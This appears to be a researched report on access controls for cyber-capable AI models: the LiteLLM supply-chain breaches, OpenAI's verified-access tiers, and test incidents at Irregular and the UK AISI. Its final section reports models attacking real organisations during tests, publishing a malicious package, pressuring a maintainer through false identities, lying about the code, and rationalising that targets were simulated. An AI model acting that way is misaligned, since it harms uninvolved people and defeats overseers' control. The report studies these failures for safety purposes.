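In August two security companies published counts of the victims. Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) describes an archive of 433,909 stolen files and traces 118,829 records in it, all from automated build systems, to 2,488 corporate web domains. CloudSEK (2026) counted more than 2,500 potentially affected organisations, along with 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test programs. The pipeline and file totals are so close that they are probably the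 same count, and a single pipeline may account for several files.

The totals probably cover more than the widely reported 40-minute window. LiteLLM is downloaded 97 million times a month, or about 90,000 times in an average 40 minutes, which is fewer than the number of records Hudson Rock traced to particular companies. SOCRadar (2026) reports that analysis from August puts the start of the exposure before that window. Some of the stolen records also show activity by the tampered Trivy scanner, so the archive seems to mix victims of the two compromises. Estimates of the amount stolen differ by a factor of more than a thousand. Hudson Rock's archive is 153 gigabytes compressed, while eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* mentions another report that puts the stolen material at 195 terabytes. Hudson Rock and CloudSEK both sell this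 kind of intelligence, which gives them a reason to stress the scale.

Three of the eleven Glasswing launch partners that Anthropic named appear in these findings. Hudson Rock names Amazon Web Services and Cisco. ITPro's *The LiteLLM supply chain attack this year could be the biggest ever* reports that CloudSEK names Cisco and Nvidia but stresses that exposure does not prove that anyone broke into them.

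The evidence for Cisco is better. SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relayed a BleepingComputer report that attackers had used credentials from the Trivy compromise to enter Cisco's internal development environment and had copied more than 300 private code repositories, some belonging to banks and US government agencies. The SANS update covers 3 to 8 April, which includes the day Anthropic announced Cisco as a partner. Hudson Rock later found records from Cisco's build systems in the archive and inferred which keys the attackers had probably used.

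The evidence about Amazon is much weaker. Hudson Rock lists the company by its web domain, and such attributions can be wrong. In one case, an email address pointed to the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the stolen data came from the systems of its subsidiary AdsWizz. Hudson Rock spotted the mistake by checking the server names, which not every record contains.

So an entry on the list is evidence that malicious code ran on a machine connected with the organisation and sent secrets to the attackers. It does not show that the secrets still worked, that anyone used them or that they gave access to anything important. In some cases, attackers clearly did use them to get into important systems. Hudson Rock describes six serious breaches in the wider campaign, including those at Mercor, Cisco and the European Commission, though it says much of its account of how the attackers got in is likely rather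 than certain.

A company's absence from the list is also weak evidence that it was unaffected. Hudson Rock traced just over a quarter of the files in the archive to a company. GitGuardian (2026) points out that many of the stolen records hold passwords and keys with no sign of whose they are, so nobody can warn the owners. TechRadar reports that some of the credentials still worked nearly five months after the theft.

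The attackers could also have collected keys that gave access to Mythos Preview. The malware gathered keys to Anthropic's models, and many partners were already testing Mythos Preview in the weeks before the launch. If a partner had left such a key on an infected build system on 24 March, it would have been stolen. Hudson Rock did not report finding one, but its account does not show that every partner checked, or that Anthropic replaced the partners' keys as a precaution.

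### The second LiteLLM compromise

After the March attack, LiteLLM's developers applied the usual remedies. They replaced their keys, separated the steps of their build, locked many of the tools they relied on to specific versions, and began signing releases so users could verify their origin. Seven months later, attackers published another malicious version of LiteLLM.

The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that on 27 May someone at LiteLLM accidentally put a file containing an administrator's key on a public website for sharing code. The team removed the file after about three hours, according to GitGuardian, and noted that the key needed cancelling, but nobody cancelled it. On 10 October an attacker used the key to get into an internal service, found credentials there that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code, and then stole two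 more engineers' credentials.

On 21 October the attacker used these credentials to release version 1.107.0. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account tied to a physical device in its office, but had relaxed that rule earlier the same week to release updates more often. After the change, any two engineers could start and approve a release, and the attacker had the credentials of more than two. An outside researcher reported the malicious version within half an hour, and PyPI quarantined it after an hour and three quarters.

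Some of the March remedies did not help. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release system built and signed the malicious version, so a user who checked the signature would have confirmed that the release came from LiteLLM. The official ready-made packages, safe in March, were infected this time, but the private version for enterprise customers was not.

The new malware was also a greater threat to AI services because, according to GitGuardian, it searched LiteLLM's database, where an organisation may store the keys to every AI provider it uses. GitGuardian found no source connecting the October attack with the one in March, and does not link the October attack to any restricted AI model.

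An audit describes a supplier only on the day of the audit, and a September audit of LiteLLM could not have found the decisive weakness because it appeared afterwards. The assessor would have seen a company that had suffered a serious attack, hired outside investigators and tightened its procedures. The forgotten key had already been valid for more than three months, but the rule that would have blocked the release was still in force. LiteLLM dropped that rule a few days before the later attack.

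### Why shared suppliers matter

The earlier estimate that fifty partners have a 40 percent chance of at least one breach a year assumed that each partner has a 1 percent annual risk, independent of the others. But partners that use the same component can be breached together.

On that assumption, the chance that ten or more partners suffer a breach in the same year is less than one in a billion. Now suppose that the whole risk comes from one component that all fifty use, and that compromising it exposes them all. Each partner's risk is still 1 percent, and the expected number of breaches is still one every two years, but there is now a 1 percent chance that all fifty are breached at once.

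In this example, sharing suppliers lowers the chance of at least one breach from 40 percent to 1 percent. That matters if the main fear is that a single thief gets hold of the capability, because one breach then does nearly as much damage as fifty. But real partners also have their own weaknesses, and the shared risk adds to those. A mass failure is also harder to handle. A developer can suspend one suspicious account without much thought, but suspending fifty would stop the defensive work that the programme exists to support. During an attack on a widely used component, the developer might be unable to tell quickly which of the fifty were safe.

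Vetting partners one at a time does not reveal this risk, because each might have excellent security and a sensible reason for using a popular tool. A developer would have to ask all of them which components they use and compare the answers. Anthropic may well do this, but it did not mention it in the rules it published in October.

LiteLLM alone is a biased sample for judging how often such components fail, because it became well known for failing. Still, two compromises in seven months would be unlikely if the annual risk were 1 percent, and the March attack had already gone through one other widely used tool before it reached LiteLLM.

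### The weak point was a supplier

Anthropic chose its partners because they maintain important software. The contractor and Mercor, by contrast, got their access or information through work they had been hired to do, so stricter vetting of Cisco or Apple would have made no difference to either of them.

Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, who thought a leak was nearly inevitable because thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access. He was right that wider access makes a leak more likely, but this leak came from outside the partner companies. A full count of the people with access must also include everyone at Anthropic's suppliers who could reach the model. Anthropic has not published that count for Mythos Preview.

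Anthropic, like its suppliers, was a weak point. Before the launch, it had left details of Mythos in a database that anyone could read, which is how Fortune was able to reveal the model's existence. Like the Mercor breach, this lapse exposed information rather than the model itself.

The two failures behind the incident need different remedies. Security audits might have made the theft from Mercor less likely, but they would have done less to stop an employee of another company who was willing to share access with friends. To make such sharing harder, a developer can tie each log-in to one person and one company-managed computer, and look for use at odd times or from odd places. Anthropic's October rules require some of these controls from partners in its highest tier. The same controls would be at least as useful for its own contractors.

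### No known harm

Defenders of selective access can reasonably reply that nobody is known to have attacked anything with the model, and that the intrusion apparently stayed within one vendor's environment. A letter published by the Office of Congressman Latta noted that the model's weights were not stolen in the incident. Anthropic could therefore cut the group off, and as far as anyone has reported, the group was left with nothing it could run on its own computers. The intrusion probably did not shorten the partners' head start either. OpenAI did far more to shorten it by putting a comparable model on general sale before the end of April.

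The incident therefore barely weakens the case for Glasswing on the comparative readings of "ensure", because a general release in April would have given the same model to this group and everyone else. Only the absolute reading, on which no unauthorised person ever uses the capability, is plainly false.

The reply is weaker as evidence about the next breach. The claim that the group did nothing harmful comes from the group itself. Anthropic could check the claim against its usage records, since every request went through a hosted model, but it had not published a check by late April. Anthropic said it had found no wider effects on the day the story was first reported, when its investigation had barely begun. The assurance relayed a week later is stronger evidence, though it came without details.

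The outcome depended on the intruders being hobbyists who wanted to try new models. Criminals might have achieved a good deal with the same two weeks of access. Landolt and colleagues roughly estimate that an attacker with Mythos Preview has about an 8 percent chance of finding a given flaw and building an exploit for it within two weeks. An attacker who pursued twenty flaws at once would have about an 80 percent chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Those estimates may be too low, because The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for exploits overnight and found working ones in the morning.

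Monitoring might have stopped criminals sooner. If Tom's Hardware is right that the group avoided cybersecurity requests for fear of discovery, then Anthropic's monitoring limited what the group did even though Anthropic hadn't noticed them. Someone trying to build exploits would have had to risk discovery. That risk depends on how quickly Anthropic acts on an alert and whether it monitored the vendor's environment as closely as it monitored its partners.

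Lindner concluded that if a random online forum could get in, China must already have done so. The incident shows that getting in was not very hard for someone with the right contact. It is not evidence that any state did so, and Anthropic reported no other problems with access. But the public learned of this group because it showed the model to a journalist, and a spy agency would have kept quiet.

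## OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber: verifying people by the thousand

Anthropic chose the organisations that joined Project Glasswing. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber instead let individuals apply by proving who they were, and by November 2026 it had thousands of members. OpenAI cannot know that many people well, so it relies more on account security, monitoring and limits on what its models will do at each tier. Verified individuals can still join, but OpenAI now reserves its most dangerous models for organisations it approves separately.

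### How the tiers developed

OpenAI launched the programme on 5 February 2026 alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, its most capable model for security work at the time. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that OpenAI relaxed some filters for people who had verified their identity because a request such as "find vulnerabilities in my code" does not reveal what the user intends. Researchers who needed a more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only tier.

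In April, a week after Anthropic announced Glasswing, OpenAI said it would expand Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals verified themselves on a web page and enterprises requested access for their teams. Members who gave further proof that they worked in security could ask for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less often and could analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 participating companies. Five of them were also Glasswing launch partners.

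In May 2026, OpenAI published *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, which compares how the access tiers responded to a request for an exploit for a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refused and offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the exploit and a vulnerable practice server to try it on, but refused to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to that as well, and built a tool to attack the site, which it tested on a local copy. OpenAI had trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less, so it was little more skilled than GPT-5.5.

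That changed in August. OpenAI had by then brought the programme under the name Daybreak and divided it into two tiers, Blue for most defenders and Red for work such as penetration testing. Red came with GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be better at some kinds of attack as well as more willing. In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reported how often each version completed a set of advanced requests, such as chaining exploits together or bypassing a log-in:

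| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary user | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference here because it removed only the filters. GPT-5.6 Sol still had the refusals that OpenAI had trained into it.

The newest Red model, GPT-6 Cyber, came out on 5 November. It was the first of the programme's specialised models that OpenAI classed as "Critical" for cyber capability, the level above "High" in its safety policy. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that it completed 95 percent of the tasks in a test of remote attacks, while the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra refused all of them for a Blue user. By the end of November, OpenAI's terms were as follows:

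| Model | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Only with separate approval |

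An individual who passes the identity check therefore gets no special treatment on OpenAI's strongest models. Individuals can't apply for Red either, though a few have access as exceptions. In August, OpenAI had described both tiers as open to approved individuals.

### The argument against hand-picking

*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) explains why OpenAI wanted a broad programme. Attackers are already experimenting with AI, and many defenders work in small teams that no developer would think to invite. OpenAI therefore did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed clear criteria, such as identity checks and other evidence of trustworthiness, which it could apply equally to everyone and increasingly automate.

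The best example in favour of this approach is Max Justicz, a startup's chief technology officer who looks for security flaws as a hobby. Fernholz reports in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?* that Justicz used GPT-5.6 Sol through Daybreak Blue to find a severe flaw that could have let attackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a widely used operating system. The model found it in two hours, and Justicz told the maintainers, who patched it. Glasswing chose organisations for the software they maintain, so it would probably never have given him access.

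But Justicz had joined by uploading a photo of his driving licence, and a criminal with a valid licence could have done the same. The main weakness of an open programme, compared with a list drawn up by the developer, is that the people who most want to misuse the model will apply, and they can learn what to prepare from the published criteria. To get access through a list, a criminal would have to be on it already or break into an organisation that is.

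A larger membership makes this worse. If one in a thousand verified members means harm, a programme with 5,000 members would have five such people on average, and a more than 99 percent chance of having at least one. An open programme is therefore very unlikely to meet the absolute reading of "ensure". It has to limit the harm a bad member can do, which is presumably why Blue withholds so much.

The 2 percent completion rate makes Blue look safer than it is, though. OpenAI's test measured how often Blue completed requests for advanced attacks, whereas Justicz asked the model to look for bugs, which Blue is meant to allow. A thief could use Blue to find a flaw and then have a less restricted model write the exploit. Justicz thought OpenAI had recently made Blue worse at finding vulnerabilities, so the gap may be smaller now.

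OpenAI has also partly departed from its own argument. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, pointed out in April that OpenAI's best security tools already required an extra application, which did not seem very different from Glasswing. OpenAI's current criteria include the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is a judgement about importance much like the one Anthropic made. Anthropic has meanwhile opened its own tiers to applications, so the two companies now differ less than they did in April. Both admit fewer people, and choose them more carefully, as the capabilities get stronger.

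OpenAI can also reach small defenders through approved security and consulting firms. *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a scheme in which firms including Accenture, IBM and KPMG use the models on behalf of clients, who get the findings but can't use the models themselves. A hospital with no security staff can benefit without passing any check itself. OpenAI then depends on very large firms to control which of their employees use the model and on whose systems.

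### What an identity check establishes

According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individuals go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check. Persona, an outside company, processes the photo of the ID. If the checks work, OpenAI knows who is responsible for an account. This deters some misuse, because the police could find that person, and makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name.

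It shows very little about what the person intends. Somebody with no criminal record may be about to commit a first crime, or may have taken money to apply on someone else's behalf. Applicants also describe their planned work, but they can lie. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access*, its application form for enterprises, that the measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse".

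An identity check also can't show that the verified person is still the one using the account a month later. OpenAI has dealt with this more thoroughly, and now requires individual members to have a physical security key, a small device that holds a log-in secret nobody can copy off it. A thief who tricks a member into typing a password on a fake website still can't log in without the device. Existing members had until 1 October to comply, a month later than OpenAI had first announced. Anyone who turns the protection off can lose access and has to verify again.

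Organisations follow different rules, and their programs often reach the model with an access key, which is just a string of characters. The malicious versions of LiteLLM collected this kind of secret. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses that the organisation has registered, so a stolen key should not work from a thief's own computer. OpenAI's help pages mention this rule only for GPT-6 Cyber, so a key for GPT-5.6 Cyber, which completed 95 percent of the advanced requests, may have less protection.

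None of these measures prevents a member from sharing access on purpose. A verified person can log in with the physical key and type in a friend's questions. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, the contract for enterprises, forbids members to share or sell access without OpenAI's written consent. Members must report suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend them whenever it thinks this is necessary. A company must also cover third parties' losses if someone breaks the rules with its account. These terms give an honest company good reasons to watch its staff, but they will not deter a company set up to resell access.

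### The market in resold access

Some people sell access to AI models illegally. On 24 November the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned about attackers who use automated frameworks built for penetration testing. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports that they often combine these frameworks with open models or with model access from illegal resellers. The security firm Infrawatch had found such frameworks on 8,105 machines. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC had seen a significant rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, some of which had shut down services or broken into systems.

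Neither report connects the resellers with OpenAI or Daybreak. The attacks are also poor evidence that trusted access has leaked, because they relied on simple weaknesses such as default passwords and badly configured systems. An open model with its safeguards removed is enough to try a default password, so an attacker would not need GPT-6 Cyber for that.

The warning matters to OpenAI because it shows that people already buy and sell accounts. A verified account, with fewer refusals, should fetch a higher price than an ordinary one, which gives resellers a reason to obtain them. Resellers could steal these accounts, recruit members who want the money, or pay people to pass the identity check. Physical keys make theft much harder but do less against the other two methods. To catch those, OpenAI would have to notice that many people are using one person's account.

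### Privacy and monitoring

OpenAI needs records to notice this. By default, it keeps business customers' prompts and the models' answers for up to 30 days so that it can investigate abuse. Some customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither. In April, OpenAI warned that its more permissive models might not be fully available under this arrangement. It was especially cautious about third-party platforms such as cloud services, where it may know less about the user and the purpose of the request.

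Under zero retention, OpenAI's filters still check each request as it arrives, but they check each one separately. A user might ask for a list of a hospital's public servers, then for a program that scans them, and then for a way to keep the scan out of the hospital's logs. The first two requests could easily come from the hospital's own security team. The third looks much worse after the other two than it does alone, but a filter that keeps no record of earlier requests would never check them together. OpenAI made similar points in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), and added that attackers may test the safeguards repeatedly or spread their work across several accounts.

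Keeping logs creates problems for honest users, however. Hospitals and banks may have promised not to let outsiders store their data. Security firms' conversations with the model describe flaws in clients' systems that nobody has fixed yet, so a month of these logs would be valuable to attackers, as would Anthropic's backlog of unpatched flaws.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers to accept 30 days of log retention for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. OpenAI is trying a compromise called Private Safety Processing. The customer stores the conversations on its own systems, and an automated process looks for suspicious patterns across them. If it finds any, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how serious it is, while the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI now requires this of any organisation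 that wants to use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention.

How well this works probably depends on who is misusing the account. If a thief has stolen it from an honest company, the company can read the alert and see that none of its staff did the work, which OpenAI could not easily have known. If the company is dishonest, nobody trustworthy reads the full alert. OpenAI sees only a category such as exploit development, which is also normal work for a legitimate penetration tester. OpenAI can suspend the account and ask for an explanation, but it will sometimes suspend honest testers too.

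OpenAI has kept the right to go further with particular customers by storing the conversations its filters flag and having staff read them, in order to investigate or prevent severe risks. It promises to tell the customer in writing first. That is fair to honest companies, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to stop any misuse before the review starts.

The restriction on other companies' platforms has loosened since April. Approved customers can now use some Daybreak models through Amazon's cloud service, but they must still enrol with OpenAI first, according to *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*. This in effect leaves OpenAI in control of the vetting.

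### Honest users turned away, and the missing figures

Filters and failed checks also keep out people with good reasons to use the models. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the leading developers' models were refusing requests from many defenders. In one case, the AI company Hugging Face was investigating a break-in when the safeguards on Anthropic's models misclassified its work as an attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Hugging Face turned to open-weight models instead. Daybreak was not involved in this case, but it is meant to solve this kind of problem.

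Verification can also fail honest users. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue*, a user on OpenAI's forum described having access for more than a month, losing it through OpenAI's error and then failing the new check. Support staff said they could not change the result. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, another user, a member since April, reported that their work account could not use the newly required log-in protection, and that a new personal account passed Persona's check but still did not get access. These are only two complaints, and OpenAI may have had reasons it did not share. But it has confirmed the technical error, apologised for it and told the affected members to apply again.

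OpenAI has not explained the error. If it only damaged some records, it mainly inconvenienced honest members. If it let through people who should have failed, some of Blue's members had not been properly vetted, and what they did with their access matters more than the inconvenience.

Outsiders can't tell how common either kind of mistake is. OpenAI has published precise figures for how often its models comply with requests, but its announcements and help pages don't give the number of applications, approvals, refusals, suspensions or confirmed cases of misuse. The only figure for membership is "thousands", and OpenAI has not said how many of those members have Red. Nobody has publicly reported an attack by a verified member using this access. That could be because members behave well or because OpenAI rarely catches those who don't, and it is hard to say which without knowing how many accounts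 OpenAI has investigated or closed.

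## Two approved testers whose trials reached real systems

A partner can pass every check, keep its log-ins safe and mean no harm, and a model can still attack strangers from the partner's computers. This happened in 2026 at two organisations that test AI models: Irregular, a security company that works for several AI developers, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The developers trusted both with models whose filters were off. While working on exercises the testers had set, the models attacked real people and companies.

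### Why testers get models without filters

A developer needs to know what a model can do before deciding who should have it and which requests to block. A test with the filters on reveals little about what a criminal could do after getting past them, so developers switch them off for approved testers. In Irregular's tests, Anthropic's models kept their safety training but ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect its public models. Anthropic acknowledges in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that this is "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

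The tests were mostly capture-the-flag exercises. The tester invents a company, builds a small network for it, hides a piece of information on one machine and tells the model to break in and fetch it. The model chooses its own method and may work for many hours without further instructions. Testers call each attempt a run. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the company typically has two or three days to do thousands of runs before a model's release. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 runs probably won't appear in 100 runs, but it should appear about five times in 50,000.

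Whoever designs the exercise has a difficult choice about whether to give the model internet access. Without it, the model may seem less dangerous than it is, because real attackers download tools and look things up. But access also lets the model reach other people's systems.

### Irregular: a connection nobody knew was open

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records for tests in which a Claude model might have reached the internet. It reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation unrelated to the exercise.

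Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but Irregular's test environment did have access. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies and reports that neither knew the connection was open. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look for the hidden information. A model that has been told it is offline has some reason to treat any website it reaches as part of the exercise, so the false statement probably did more harm than saying nothing would have.

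In the most damaging incident, Irregular had invented a company whose name matched a real website. Its usual background check had missed the site because few people knew of it. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented company, found the real one online and broke into it. It took log-in details and got into a database of live records. In all four runs, the model identified the company as real but continued.

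Mythos 5 caused the second incident by publishing a harmful package on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 outside systems, which Anthropic believes all belonged to security companies that scan new packages. One company's system leaked login details, which the model used to enter that company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and unacceptable, but it then concluded that the internet it could see was simulated.

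In the third incident, the test environment automatically shut down an unreleased research model's target machine after 24 hours. The model then scanned about 9,000 other targets for an alternative and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as real.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it reached had not detected anything.

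Irregular says the attacks were hard to spot because logs from a hacking test are full of hacking. Ordinary monitoring tools flag most of what the model is supposed to do, and the attacks on real systems came in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. This explains how a reviewer could miss an attack on the wrong target, but not the open connection, which someone could have found by checking the environment before the tests began.

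Anthropic's first search was also incomplete. It used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts (the records of what a model wrote and did in each run), but they overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. In one, from January, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to find a way to abandon its task. That incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, including several weeks after Anthropic announced the results of its review.

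Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second, much wider search. An automated first pass over 481 million transcripts picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents again and nothing else as serious. It caught every case Anthropic already knew about, so it seems fairly unlikely to have missed a fifth incident of the same kind.

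Other developers had the same problem. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes an OpenAI test with Irregular in which the model was supposed to be offline but attacked a real site that had the same name as the invented target. Irregular traces its customers' disclosures to a single exercise. That fits the incident with the matching name, but does not fully agree with Anthropic's report that its first three incidents came from three different exercises.

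The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* concluded that the fault lay in the supply chain for testing rather than in four separate models. The later evidence shows that the models were partly at fault too, but the article is right about the supply chain because, as with LiteLLM, one supplier's mistake affected several customers at once.

### AISI: a connection opened on purpose

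AISI set out to compare two simulated networks, one new and one already in use. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI had given the models internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' classifiers, which it is allowed to do as a trusted tester. It had not told the models to leave outsiders alone, because this had not seemed necessary for models with safety training.

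Between 25 and 28 July, models went beyond the exercise and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs affected, and the rest of the breakdown follows from AISI's figures.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
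| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It created false identities and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that when another user called the code malicious, the model denied it and replaced the code, claiming to have corrected an accident. One model also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later runs found and reused its accounts.

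AISI learned of this on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the model's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines.

That is a good response, and far quicker than the three months at Irregular. But the activity had started up to three days earlier, and the alert came from general monitoring that was not built to watch the tests. The model triggered it by using Tor to get around some of GitHub's restrictions. If the model had used only ordinary connections, AISI might have found out much later.

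AISI's response doesn't seem to have protected the project either. According to Infobae, the run ended because it had used up its allotted time, after the maintainer had refused a second time. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that this depended on people being careful.

### The causes compared

| | Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
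| Instructions | Stated that the model was offline, with no limits on where to search | Did not forbid using the internet against outsiders |
| Trouble with the exercise | Some targets were out of reach or shut down | Some instructions wrongly implied that no permitted solution existed |
| How the activity came to light | Anthropic's search, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | AISI's general security monitoring |
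| Time until discovery | About three months, and about seven for the fourth incident | Three days at most |
| Effect on outsiders | Models entered real systems and took data | No known harm |

A sealed environment would have prevented the Irregular incidents, but it would not have suited AISI, which wanted the models to have a connection. Other partners can therefore learn more from the causes the two cases share. In both, the filters were off, nobody was watching the runs live, and the instructions did not clearly identify the systems the model had to leave alone.

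Broken exercises made the problem worse at both testers, because a model that can't solve a task as intended tends to look for another way. Anthropic tested a simple remedy on its research model by replaying the run from the point where the target disappeared, with an added instruction that the model could end a faulty exercise without penalty. In every replay, the model gave up within four steps. This remedy would not prevent every case, because some models at AISI went outside the exercise even though they had everything they needed to solve it.

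### Honest partners and uncontained models

Neither tester misused its access, so selection worked in both cases. No outsider obtained the models, so custody worked too. The two cases therefore satisfy even the absolute reading of "ensure", yet strangers' systems were still broken into. Containment is a separate condition, which a partner can fail while meeting the other two.

Stricter vetting of the usual kind would hardly have helped. Irregular and AISI specialise in testing dangerous models, and AISI publishes guidelines on building sandboxes. Few applicants would look better on reputation or expertise. Security questionnaires mostly cover how a company keeps intruders out, but here the danger came from software the testers were running themselves. Irregular notes that few tools exist to protect third parties from a capable AI inside an organisation.

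To assess containment, a developer would have to check what the model can connect to in the partner's environment, who is watching it and how quickly they can stop it. The developer would also have to repeat these checks. Irregular points out that new websites appear all the time, so an invented website name that was safe last year may belong to someone today.

Developers relax filters for vetted users because they think of filters as protection against bad users, but filters also restrain the model itself. Anthropic found that the classifiers on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked all three incidents it disclosed in July. An unvetted customer running the same exercises with Fable 5 would probably have harmed nobody. Trusted partners get the version of the model whose safety depends most on their own precautions.

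### From a testing error to a fault in the models

In July Anthropic described the Irregular incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models. It reasoned that the models had been told they were offline and arguably had reasonable grounds to think the targets were simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped by itself.

By 9 September Anthropic had changed its mind, writing that it should not have made strong claims about what the models believed based on what they said they believed. It now identified two faults, biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to continue the task when this could do harm.

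The evidence for biased reasoning is fairly strong. Anthropic showed the results Mythos 5 had received during its run, one at a time, to separate copies of the same model. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real at only about 1 percent of its steps. So the model could recognise the real internet but seldom did so during the task.

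Anthropic also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. When Mythos 5 was about to commit to the harmful package, stronger signs of a real target made it far more likely to write that the target might be real, but it still went ahead in roughly 45 percent of replays, about as often as before. An unambiguous statement that the site was live on the public internet did stop it from uploading the package there. The research model's decision to stop was largely luck, since it backed off within ten steps in only 5.5 percent of replays from the same point.

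On 23 October Anthropic and AISI published separate analyses of the GitHub attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 percent of Anthropic's replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. Infobae reports that a warning about real people, placed in the model's notes before the attack began, cut that rate from 83 to 13 percent. Once the attack had started, the model stopped in only 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when the researchers inserted explicit evidence that the developers were real.

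AISI's results give less reason to rely on warnings. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the attack rate did not fall when AISI edited the summary of the model's progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, add that the model often attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were the worst.

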